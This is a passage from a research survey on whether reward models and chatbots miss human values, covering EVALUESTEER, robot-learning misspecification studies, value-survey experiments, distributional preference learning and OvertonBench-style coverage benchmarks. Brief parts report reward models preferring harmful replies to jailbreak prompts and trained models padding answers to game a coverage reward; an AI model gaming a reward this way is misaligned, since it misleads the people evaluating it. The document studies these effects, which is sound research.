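EVALUESTEER tests whether a reward model can use a description of someone's values and tastes to predict which of two replies that person would prefer. Ghate and colleagues took 24 survey questions, the ten behind the axes and 14 others, and matched each with a real user's prompt from PRISM. GPT-4o then wrote two replies to each prompt that leaned opposite ways on the survey question, without mentioning the survey. It also rewrote the replies to be long or short, hard or easy to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold.

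Each prompt has four replies for each of these four style contrasts, because either stance can come in either style. Four replies make six pairs, so the benchmark has 24 × 4 × 6 = 576 pairs. Ghate and colleagues combined 18 sets of values, taken from survey respondents, with 16 sets of style preferences to create 288 simulated users. Testing every pair for every user gives 165,888 comparisons. All of them reuse the same 384 replies to 24 prompts, so the results could depend heavily on how GPT-4o wrote those replies.

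Ghate and colleagues tested two reward models and four general language models acting as judges. The best model picked the right reply 42% of the time with no information about the user, and about 75% of the time with a full profile of roughly 200 statements about values and four about style. When the profile contained only the relevant statements, the best models scored above 99%. That score is high partly because the researchers kept only conversations in which another model, GPT-4.1, chose correctly when given the relevant statements. Still, the gap suggests that the models can recognise a value in a reply but often fail to work out which of a person's many values applies.

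Without a profile, the models favoured replies that gave little importance to God, national pride and respect for authority, and overall they leaned towards secular and self-expression values. About 29% of the 94,000 survey respondents fall in that quarter of the map, while 41% fall in the opposite quarter, with traditional and survival values. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model gets no profile of the user, so these default leanings would shape a chatbot.

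Ghate and colleagues also tested cases where values and style conflicted. One reply matched the user's values in a style the user disliked, and the other had the right style but fitted the user's values less well. The profile didn't indicate which mattered more. On average, the six models chose the reply with the right style 33 percentage points more often, or in about two cases out of three. For one of the dedicated reward models, the difference was 47 points. The researchers suspected that 200 statements about values might be obscuring the relevant one, so they repeated the test with four statements of each kind, and the models still favoured style.

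This fits other evidence that reward models respond too much to the form of a reply, but the comparison was somewhat uneven. The long replies averaged 218 words and the short ones 49, while the difference in values could be slight. On abortion, for example, the reply that counted as misaligned was sometimes just more neutral. A model might follow style in such cases because the difference in style was larger. Testing this would require pairs in which people found the differences in style and values equally noticeable.

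The benchmark also omits whatever the survey omits. Ghate and colleagues mention Indigenous world views and non-Western ideas about relationships between people as examples, and they warn that developers who optimise for the benchmark could marginalise communities whose values the survey leaves out.

### Two lists side by side

Obi and colleagues drew their seven headings from philosophy journals, and Atari and colleagues drew their six foundations from moral psychology. If both lists covered nearly everything people care about, most entries on one should have a counterpart on the other. The table matches each foundation with the nearest heading, considering the narrower values that Obi and colleagues describe under each heading.

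| Foundation | Nearest heading, with the relevant narrower values | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Empathy and helpfulness (compassion, altruism) | Clear |
| Equality | Justice and rights (equity, fairness) | Clear |
| Proportionality | Justice and rights (fairness, restitution) | Partial |
| Authority | Duty and accountability (obeying the law) | Partial |
| Loyalty | Civility and tolerance (collaboration) | Weak |
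| Purity | Well-being and peace (spiritual health) | Weak |

The seven headings cover two of the six foundations (33%) if only clear matches count, and four (67%) if partial matches count too, so the result depends on how loosely one reads the wording. Loyalty and purity have no match under either count, because collaborating politely with anyone is very different from siding with one's own group, and spiritual health doesn't require chastity. Obi and colleagues excluded 1,623 articles because they judged the values discussed to have no meaningful bearing on AI, and some of those articles may well have been about loyalty or purity.

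In the other direction, the foundations clearly match only two of the seven headings, or three if partial matches count. Information seeking and wisdom have no counterpart, which is understandable, since wanting to know where to get a flu vaccination isn't a moral intuition. But these two headings accounted for 68% of the items that Obi and colleagues labelled by hand in HH-RLHF, and an auditor who used only the moral foundations couldn't classify those items.

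Even a clear match can be incomplete. The "justice and rights" category matches the equality foundation because both include fair treatment, but Obi and colleagues also put privacy, freedom, autonomy and animal rights in that category. The definitions of the six foundations mention none of these. A reward model could respond to all six foundations and still score a reply the same whether or not it gives away someone's address.

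## Experiments in which the missing value is known in advance

When a search for gaps in a real value model finds nothing, the model may have no gaps or the search may have missed them. The only direct way to test a detection method is to use it on a model with a gap the researchers already know about, usually because they created it. Robots are well suited to this because their movements can be scored on a short list of features, and an experimenter can leave one out completely. With a large neural network, it is hard to be sure that the model contains no information about a value.

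### A robot with a feature missing

In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) describe a person who pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther away from her. The robot has a feature for distance to the table but none for distance from people. Her push also changes the arm's distance to the table, so the robot wrongly learns to carry things closer to the table.

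Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues extended their work two years later in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). The paper opens with an example in which a person wants a robot to keep cups close to the table, but the robot's model has no feature for that distance.

Most methods of learning from people ask which of the available objectives best explains what a person did. Bobu and colleagues also ask whether any of them explains it well. They start from a standard formula for human choice. An objective θ is a list of weights on the robot's features, and it gives each option x a cost C(x). The probability that a person chooses x is

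P(x | θ, β) = e^(−β·C(x)) / (sum of e^(−β·C(y)) over every available option y)

β measures how closely people's choices follow the costs. If β is 0, every option is equally likely, and if β is very large, people almost always choose the one with the lowest cost. With two options and β at 1, the model is the Bradley-Terry formula with costs in place of scores.

Other methods usually fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the objective, updating the robot's belief in every combination of the two after each observation:

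new belief in (θ, β) ∝ P(x | θ, β) × old belief in (θ, β)

If low values of β are most likely for every θ, no objective in the robot's model explains the person's behaviour. The robot can then ask for clarification or ignore the correction.

Suppose three paths cost 1, 2 and 3 in the robot's model, and the person picks the one that costs 3. If β is 1, the probability of that choice is

e^(−3) / (e^(−1) + e^(−2) + e^(−3)) = 0.09

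If β is 0, the probability is 0.33. The choice is therefore 3.7 times as likely if the robot's costs have nothing to do with what the person wants. A robot that started with equal probability on the two values of β would now assign 79% probability to β = 0. After three such choices, it would assign 98%.

### Results with real people

For the 2020 paper, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The features in the robot's model were efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. The researchers told people what to aim for and so knew in each case whether the model included it.

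| Instruction | In the robot's model? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right objective with high confidence, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | No clear objective, and very low confidence in all of them |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | From some demonstrations, high confidence that the aim was to avoid the laptop |
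| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Often unclear from one demonstration, but the right objective from all 12 together |

The first two results are what a working detector should produce. In the last, the robot was unsure even though its model had the right feature. The best path by its formula drops straight to the table and stays just above it, but most people lowered the cup gradually. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing value from a wrong assumption about how people act.

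They also tested corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving. The full calculation is too slow for this, so they estimate β from the effort in the push:

estimated β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, and u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. The constant k is the number of dimensions in a push, and λ is the weight on effort. Someone who wants the cup lower will push roughly straight down, so u will be close to u* and the estimate will be high. If she pushes mostly sideways, she probably wants something else.

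Another 12 people each made single corrections to the cup's angle, its distance from the table or its distance from them. Bobu and colleagues recorded the pushes and then ran their method with different features removed from the robot's model, so the same push could serve as an example of both a known value and a missing one. Estimates of β were significantly higher when the model included the feature the person was correcting.

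In a final study, 12 people corrected a robot that learned during the task, with β either fixed or estimated. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, its movements were significantly closer to the target if β was estimated. When it had the feature, the two methods did about equally well. People noticed fewer unwanted changes when β was estimated, but they didn't rate the robot as better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. Detecting the gap kept the robot from learning the wrong thing, but the robot still lacked the missing feature.

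### When another feature explains the choice

The third result in the table is the most worrying for applying this method to reward models. People were protecting their clothes from the coffee, but some of their paths also happened to avoid the laptop, so avoiding the laptop was a plausible but wrong explanation of their behavior. Bobu and colleagues consider this perhaps the biggest limitation of their work. The more objectives a model can express, the more likely one of them will roughly fit any given choice, making a missing value look like slight noise.

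In the example with three paths, suppose the robot also has an objective of avoiding the laptop, under which the chosen path has a cost of 1 and the others have costs of 2 and 3. With β at 1, the choice has a probability of 0.67, twice the 0.33 it has at β = 0, so it is no longer evidence that something is missing.

If the person next picks a path that costs 3 under both objectives, the two choices together have a probability of 0.67 × 0.09 = 0.06 under the laptop objective and 0.33 × 0.33 = 0.11 at β = 0, so the robot should again suspect a gap. This works only because the person's real concern and avoiding the laptop favored different paths in the second situation. Bobu and colleagues therefore call for large and varied data.

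A reward model can express far more objectives than a robot with three features. But if the responses that protect privacy in its training data also tend to be shorter, the model can predict people's choices well by favouring short responses. The data would need to include long responses that protect privacy and short ones that don't to expose the error.

### What people choose and what models offer

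Another advantage of the robot experiments was that a person can push an arm in any direction, so a value missing from the robot's model still affects what she does. Someone comparing chatbot responses can choose only from those on offer. If none of them reflects the missing value, her choice may still fit the model's scores, and the gap will go undetected.

Zhang and colleagues studied this problem with values they had selected in advance, the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. These stood out among four dimensions they thought might matter in a pilot with about 200 people in each of five countries. The polling company YouGov then recruited 15,000 adults, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

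Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips. Each prompt had four responses: two representing opposite ends of a value dimension, one balanced, and one default answer from the language model Llama-3.3-70B. For the 70% of prompts that covered the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, a secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0.

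People's average scores varied widely within every country, but the distributions were similar across countries. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the World Values Survey to chatbots. Its two dimensions distinguish countries well when people answer questions about God or abortion, but apparently not when they want help with writing or travel plans.

The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to judge where each answer fell. On the responses written for the survey, its judgments matched the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time. In English, the models' average scores fell almost entirely in the secular-rational and self-expression quarter of the map. To measure the mismatch, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each axis. Only 41% of people's scores were at or above both minimums. In Hindi, some models shifted towards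 traditional and survival values.

The 41% figure leaves out every case where someone picked the default Llama response, so it doesn't mean that the other 59% of people dislike what chatbots write. People picked the default 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The exclusion is reasonable because the default usually leaned secular-rational or self-expression, which gave that side two of the four options. When these choices are included, people's scores shift towards self-expression, though a substantial share in every country still falls on the survival side.

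### Training towards a known value

The survey showed that many people sometimes choose traditional or survival responses. The next experiment tested whether training could teach a chatbot to favour such responses. It used prompts from PRISM, which mostly concern subjects on which people's values differ. Zhang and colleagues replaced the participants' choices with those of a GPT-4o judge, which always picked the response closest to a chosen set of values, such as traditional values. The researchers therefore knew exactly what the chatbot should learn, and human inattention couldn't explain a failure to learn it.

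The experiment kept the prompts the same and changed where the responses came from. One version used ordinary responses from a single Llama model, and another used PRISM's original responses from 21 models. The third used sets of four responses from the Llama model, which was asked to represent diverse values in each set. This is called negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. On the survey prompts, this method had made sets much more likely to include a response expressing traditional or survival values, while making the models' word choice more random had not reliably done so.

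They tried four training methods. The simplest put ten examples of preferred responses in the chatbot's prompt. Supervised fine-tuning trained the chatbot to imitate the preferred responses, and DPO trained it on comparisons. The last, GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning, and here the judge supplied the reward. The table shows how often the judge found a small Llama chatbot closer to the target value after training than before. A figure of 50% means no change.

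| Target value and method | One model, ordinary responses | 21 models, PRISM's responses | One model, diverse responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, examples in prompt | 49.0% | 51.1% | 52.5% |
| Traditional, fine-tuning | 49.5% | 56.3% | 69.6% |
| Traditional, DPO | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Traditional, GRPO | 51.2% | 58.3% | 82.7% |
| Survival, examples in prompt | 40.1% | 49.4% | 42.8% |
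| Survival, fine-tuning | 46.9% | 61.4% | 73.9% |
| Survival, DPO | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Survival, GRPO | 49.2% | 65.0% | 79.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that all four methods fail to learn these values from PRISM's responses. That is slightly too strong, since three of the methods moved the chatbot somewhat towards survival values. But diverse responses from one model worked far better than ordinary responses from 21 models. Since the prompts and the judge were the same, the choice of responses must account for most of the difference.

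These results are about chatbots, because none of the four methods trains a separate reward model. A reward model trained on the same data would probably have similar trouble, but the experiment didn't test that. The GRPO result also shows that a chatbot can lack a value that its reward covers. The judge rewarded traditional values directly, yet the small chatbot hardly changed when the judge compared its answers with ordinary responses.

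As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the evidence that diverse sampling helps with other values is weaker because they tested only the two dimensions. Their instruction asked for "diverse values" without naming any, which is a good sign. But 40% of the sets for the survey prompts had no traditional response, and a language model may never produce a value that it doesn't associate with diversity.

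### A dataset with more variety

Zhang and colleagues sampled this way to build the Community Alignment dataset, in which people choose among four responses in conversations of two to four turns.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People who made the choices | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
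| Median conversations per person | Unknown | 6 | 26 |
| People per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The last row matters most for finding missing values because when ten people see the same four responses, their disagreements are directly visible. With one person per prompt, conflicting choices might reflect differences between people or between prompts.

The dataset's designers know about some of its gaps. They told the language model that drafted the shared prompts to avoid health, politics and human rights, among other subjects. Values that matter mainly in those areas can enter the data only through prompts that participants wrote themselves. Participants also needed some English, even to work in Hindi or Italian, and people over 55 often had trouble with the software.

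### Unexplained disagreement

Disagreement may be a sign that a model is missing something. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the model, such as a person's income or the instructions they had when choosing.

One example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Low-income students benefit greatly from hearing about Pell Grants, a form of financial aid, but richer students would rather hear about something else. Suppose 80% of users are richer and lose 1 point of value when the chatbot mentions the grants, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grants then adds an average of 1.2 points per user. But 80% of users choose the response that leaves them out, so the reward model learns to give a lower score to responses that mention them.

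Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a standard reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that people prefer a response to another drawn at random. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. In the example, the low-income students would make the same choices whether they stood to gain 10 points or 1.

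Their method can't recover this lost information, but it can indicate where hidden context matters. Instead of one score, it gives each response a range of scores with a mean μ and a spread σ. The probability that someone prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If A's mean is one point higher and both spreads are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If both spreads are 2, it wins 64% of the time. A large spread suggests that people's reactions to the response depend on something the model can't see. For a whole dataset, the researchers calculate

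r² = (variance of the means) / (variance of the means + average of σ²)

A result near 1 means the responses account for nearly all the variation in how much people value them, while a lower result means hidden context accounts for more.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset with a known gap. For half the comparisons, people were asked which response was more helpful, and for the other half, which was less harmful. A model trained on the combined data has no input showing which question people were answering. The researchers compared this model with models trained on each half, using the method above and a second version that allows ranges of any shape.

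| Training data | r², bell-shaped ranges | r², ranges of any shape |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the gap, since r² was lowest for the combined data. But an r² of 0.53 was the result for the combined data in one column and for harmlessness alone in the other. A developer with only a mixed dataset would have nothing to compare the figure with, so they couldn't tell whether it was unusually low.

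The spreads for individual responses may be more useful, because someone can read the responses with large spreads. The spreads can also make a reward model more cautious. The researchers tested each model on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. In the second version, scoring each response near the bottom of its range cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. This method required no record of which question people had answered.

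### What disagreement can reveal

The theorem on Borda counts influenced later work, including *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026). Other researchers have tried to recover the hidden groups or individuals behind a disagreement. *MiCRo* (2025) treats preference data as a mixture of choices from several unknown groups, each with its own reward function, and lets the mixture vary with the prompt.

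*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) infers a new person's reward function from a few of their choices. It describes everyone with the same set of features and varies only the weights. If someone cares about something outside that set, the method has the same problem as the robot, and may find weights that fit their choices for the wrong reasons. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends combining such methods with reward models whose features people can inspect, which would at least give someone a chance to notice what was missing.

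Disagreement also has causes other than missing values. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether it comes from lasting differences between people, from forcing them to pick one of two responses when neither expresses their view, or from both. Disagreement can also come from the improvised answers that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. A large spread might therefore mean that the response involves a neglected value, or that people found the question tedious.

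Agreement does not guarantee coverage either. Both r² and β can look good even when the model is missing a value, if the responses never differ on that value or nobody notices the difference.

### From planted gaps to unknown ones

Most of these experiments used gaps that were easier to detect than real ones are likely to be. Bobu and colleagues asked people to focus on a single feature, so a missing feature affected everything they did. A value like privacy, by contrast, might determine only a few choices in a hundred.

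Suppose people choose among the same three paths, with costs 1, 2 and 3, and that β is normally 2. If a missing value decides 3% of their choices, and those choices appear random under the model, the best estimate of β for the whole dataset falls only to about 1.85. If the missing value decided every choice, the estimate would fall to zero. A researcher would recognize 1.85 as a sign of a missing value only if they already knew that the estimate should have been 2.

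The robot experiments could supply that kind of knowledge. Bobu and colleagues worked out which levels of β indicate a gap by using pushes for which they already knew whether there was one. Nobody can calibrate a detector this way on human values that haven't been identified, so anyone using it to look for unknown gaps would have to assume that they resemble the known ones.

Methods that work on artificial data may also do worse with real people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents a way of choosing which comparisons to ask about, and tests it mainly on simulated choices that always favour the option with the higher reward. It matched or beat other methods in most of 12 simulated tasks. With choices collected from a crowd, no method predicted well, and none did better by selecting questions than by asking them at random. The paper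 suggests the crowd may have held several conflicting preferences.

A more basic problem is that researchers can plant only the gaps they think of, and they tend to pick values that are easy to define and vary. A method that finds nine out of ten planted gaps might find far fewer of the gaps people have overlooked, some of which have probably gone unnoticed because they are subtle. A failure on planted gaps is stronger evidence than a success. If a method misses a strong, clearly defined preference that someone has added to the data, it is unlikely to find a weak one that nobody has described.

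Planted gaps would be more informative if researchers made them gradually harder to find. They could remove many different values, vary how often each one decides a choice, and let some of them correlate with length or tone. Some datasets should have no gap, so that researchers can measure false alarms, and the people running the detector shouldn't know which datasets have one. Suppose a method reliably found values that decided 5% of choices but missed those that decided 1%. If it then found nothing in a real dataset, developers could reasonably rule out a missing value that decided 5% of choices, provided the tests had included values of that kind.

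## Surveys that ask people whether their view is represented

The people a system overlooks may notice gaps that no researcher thought to build into a test. Several recent studies collect people's own views on a question and check how many of those views appear in a chatbot's answers. The most direct approach is to ask the people who hold each view whether the answer represents them.

### How OvertonBench works

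Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built a test called OvertonBench. Its name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as reasonable at a given time. By their definition, an answer covers a view if most people who hold that view feel that the answer represents it. For each question,

coverage = (number of reasonable views the answer covers) / (number of reasonable views)

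A model's score is its average coverage over all the questions. This is the usual coverage ratio, with survey participants supplying the reference set.

The researchers recruited 1,208 English speakers in the United States, balanced by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. The 60 questions included 15 on political disputes such as tariffs and the death penalty, and 45 from PRISM on subjects like religion, work and family. For each of three questions, participants wrote a short statement of their own view, rated answers from eight chatbots (28,992 ratings in total), and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

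Software identifies the views by grouping people who vote alike on each other's statements, and it chooses the number of groups separately for each question. People rate how far an answer represents their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). If a group's average rating is at least 4, the answer counts as covering that group's view.

This rule is stricter than the definition. If five people give ratings of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, most of them feel fully represented, but the average is 3.4. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect disagreement within groups. The rule can't be too lenient, because a group's average can't reach 4 unless at least half its members give a 4 or a 5. Lowering the threshold in steps to 3.6 left the same three models on top.

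On average, people approved of 85% of the statements written by members of their own group and 49% of those written by members of other groups. This supports the grouping, although the check is partly circular because the groups were formed from the same votes. The 49% also suggests that some groups differ only in nuance.

### Two of six views on gun control

One question asked whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. The participants fell into six groups. Suppose an answer represents only two of them, the 61% who want stricter laws to reduce violence and the 5% who accept some regulation but affirm gun rights. Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also weight coverage by group size, which gives 0.61 + 0.05, or about 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini received these two scores, and the other seven models covered none of the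 six groups.

The weighted score matters because the plain score counts every group equally, regardless of size. On climate policy, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 each covered one of four groups, so both had a plain score of 0.25. But the group o4-mini covered included 80% of participants, while the one R1 covered included 5%.

These percentages represent very few people. The 1,208 participants answered three questions each, so about 60 people answered any one question, and 5% is about three people. On diversity programmes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered one of four groups, but its weighted score was 0.017, or one person in 60. That person's rating determined whether the model's unweighted score was 0.25 or zero.

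### What the eight chatbots covered

The table gives average coverage after an adjustment for how hard each question was.

| Model | All questions | All, weighted by group size | Political questions | PRISM questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
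| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

The scores run from 0.35 to just under 0.42 (the paper's abstract gives 0.35 to 0.41), so the average answer left out more than half the groups. Only Gemma's overall score differed reliably from the average, so the order of the other seven means little. The topic of the questions matters more than the overall ranking. DeepSeek V3 had the best score on the PRISM questions and the worst on the political ones, while o4-mini came first on the political questions and second to last on PRISM. An earlier version of the study, with 100 people and 30 questions, ranked o4-mini first overall.

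Satisfying only the largest group on every question would give a weighted score of 0.524. Of the eight models tested, only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups are harder to satisfy because people who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it.

When the researchers counted a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it, coverage rose to 0.687, or 0.768 when weighted. On an average question, 31% of the groups still found no answer that represented them well. Some of these cases may be real gaps that all the models share, and others may be tiny groups whose members are hard to please.

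Developers often aim for political neutrality, but a bland centrist answer can seem neutral and still leave out most of the views people hold. Across the seven models and 15 questions that OvertonBench shares with an earlier study of perceived political slant, models with higher coverage tended to look less neutral, with a correlation of −0.41. With only seven models, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance more than a third of the time, so this is weak evidence of a trade-off.

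### Scores for newer models

These eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and surveying people again for every release would be expensive. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict each participant's rating from their written view and ratings of other answers. Its average error was 0.66 points on the five-point scale, barely better than the 0.70 from averaging the participant's other ratings.

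The predicted scores on the 15 political questions were 0.348 for Grok-4, 0.327 for GPT-5.1 and 0.188 for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 0.362 for o4-mini in the same analysis. If these figures are right, newer models don't reliably cover more views.

The predicted ratings may not be reliable, however. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and predicted results, but it replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time, so most of each ranking still came from human ratings. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Much of the discrepancy comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranked first and people ranked seventh. Without it, the correlation is 0.68.

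### Checking answers against what people wrote

Other studies use existing text as the reference set. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) uses about 1,200 threads from three Reddit communities, which discuss economics, politics and whether someone behaved badly in a personal dispute. Its method, PluralEval, splits the comments into single claims and groups claims that express the same opinion. A chatbot then lists several plausible opinions on the topic, and a language model judges which of the commenters' opinions appear in the list.

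Coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed, because chatbots left out opposing opinions. Revealing the user's belief also made chatbots worse at judging what other people think. When asked which of two opinions from a personal-dispute thread had received more votes, GPT-4.1 was right 77.4% of the time without the user's belief and 71.2% with it. OvertonBench uses neutral questions, so it may overstate the coverage a user with known opinions gets.

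The automated matching is a weak point. In a check of 100 pairs, the judge agreed with human raters 80% of the time, and it mostly erred by matching opinions that shared a topic but differed in substance. If it labeled half of the pairs as matches, as a balanced sample suggests, up to 40% of those matches could be wrong. Such errors would inflate coverage for every model, although comparisons between models might still hold.

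A reviewer also asked whether higher scores correspond to what people perceive as pluralism. Mundada and colleagues replied that people would need to know every viewpoint in the crowd to judge this. OvertonBench avoids the difficulty by asking people only about their own view.

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, don't group opinions at all. They convert every human and model response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and they treat two responses as a match if the distance between them is no more than a set radius, ε. They define

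coverage = (human responses with a model response within ε) / (all human responses)

in-boundary rate = (model responses with a human response within ε) / (all model responses)

The second ratio, the in-boundary rate, serves as the measure of validity. In the paper's example, people suggest using a rope to lasso cattle, to lasso cows and steer, to make a swing, or as a belt. A model suggests using it to lasso cattle, to make a swing, or as a lash. The model's lasso idea matches two of the four human responses and its swing idea matches a third, so coverage is 0.75. Two of the model's three suggestions match a human response, so the in-boundary rate is 0.67. If a researcher merged the two human lasso responses, coverage would drop to 0.67.

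The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and compared each with a second, equally large sample of human responses.

| Task | Coverage, models | Coverage, second human sample | In-boundary rate, models | In-boundary rate, second human sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for an everyday object | 0.352 | 0.889 | 0.944 | 0.900 |
| Naming unrelated words | 0.386 | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.930 |
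| Harry Potter fan fiction | 0.467 | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.899 |

Nearly everything the models wrote resembled something a person had written, but the models missed most of what people wrote, especially the more unusual responses. In the fan fiction, one model tended to miss passages with characters from outside the Harry Potter books and passages in fragmentary prose.

The second human sample is an improvement because it indicates what score is attainable. OvertonBench has no such comparison, so nobody knows whether a thoughtful human writer would score 0.4 or 0.9 on it. The gap in the table still depends on the radius. For everyday objects, the models' coverage was 21% of the human figure with a small radius and 60% with a large one. The tasks also concern creativity, so a model that never suggests wearing a rope as a belt has missed an idea rather than something people care about.

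The three designs measure coverage in quite different units:

| Design | Reference set | What decides a match | What the chatbot produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| OvertonBench | Groups of survey participants | Ratings by people in the group | One answer |
| PluralEval | Opinions in Reddit comments | A language model | One list of opinions |
| Yang and colleagues | Individual human responses | Distance between texts | Many separate responses |

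Scores from different designs are therefore not comparable. For example, a chatbot that gives a different one-sided answer each time could score well on the last design and badly on the first.

### Representing a view or including it

Even within one design, the wording of the question can change what the score means. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to write answers that present many perspectives. They tested the models on OvertonBench's questions, with a language model in place of human raters. In their view, the original judge's question was whether a user would feel that the whole answer represented their opinion, which favours answers that take one side. They asked instead whether the answer contained at least one clear perspective that matched the user's.

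An answer on gun control might give one paragraph to each of the six views. Someone who wants stricter laws may feel that five-sixths of it argues for other positions, and rate it 2 for how well it represents her. If asked whether it includes her view, she may rate it 5. If people in every group reacted this way, the answer's coverage would be 0 under the first wording and 1 under the second.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their version as an adjusted test. GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 on it when told to write from multiple perspectives. That score isn't comparable with the 2025 models' average of 0.39, because Fu and colleagues changed the judge's question, the judge and the instructions to the chatbot.

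The human survey's question, "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?", is ambiguous on the same point. Some participants may have looked for a passage that stated their view, while others may have judged the answer as a whole. Including many views is closer to what pluralism means in these papers. Yet an answer can include a view in a form that its supporters would reject as a caricature, and asking them whether they feel represented is more likely to reveal this.

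A test of inclusion is also easier to exploit. Fu and colleagues rewarded their models for matching more of the reference perspectives and for making each perspective distinct. When they removed the reward for distinctness, the answers kept getting longer during training, which they interpret as padding to raise coverage. Evaluators should therefore check answers that score high on inclusion for length and repetition.

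### Who defines the reference set

As Wu and Bodhwani point out, a benchmark can't detect that an answer omits a viewpoint if that viewpoint is missing from its reference set. OvertonBench's 1,208 participants all live in the United States and speak English, so an answer with a perfect coverage score could still omit views common in India or Brazil. PluralEval depends on who posts on Reddit and what they are willing to say there. A language model generated the reference perspectives in Fu and colleagues' training data, and people only reviewed them, so views the model didn't generate are largely absent.

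Rare views may be missing even from a representative sample. If 1% of Americans hold a view, the chance that none of 60 participants holds it is 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%. When one or two participants do hold it, the grouping software may put them in a larger group, since for some questions it required at least three or five people per group. Their view is then missing from the reference set, so an answer that omits it scores no lower. On questions where the software allowed groups of one, a rare view could stay in the set, but its coverage then depended on one person's rating.

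Researchers who replace people with language models must still decide how finely to divide opinions. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online debates, found that language models tend to overestimate the number of viewpoints in a text. *DOCKET* (2026) compares model-written feedback on proposed US regulations with real public comments. About a dozen comments on one proposal yielded roughly 78 ways of framing the issue. Many were near-duplicates, which a language model then merged. Merging too few makes a chatbot that misses one view seem to miss many, while merging too many hides real differences.

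The choice of questions also limits the reference set. Someone who cares about privacy, for example, may never mention it when asked about tariffs. OvertonBench asks about contested subjects, where people know they have a view. The five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues used everyday requests, such as help with productivity, and people's values affected their choices there too.

### From a chatbot's answers to its reward model

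All these studies score what a chatbot writes. A view may be missing from its answers because the reward model doesn't reward it, but some of the studies provide evidence for other explanations.

Yang and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, from 0.3 to 1.0. Average coverage on the everyday-object task rose from 0.208 to 0.495. Fu and colleagues asked a small Qwen model to consider several perspectives, and its average match with the reference perspectives rose from 16.6 to 27.2 out of 100. Neither change altered what the models had learned, so low coverage under one setting isn't enough to show that a reward model has a gap.

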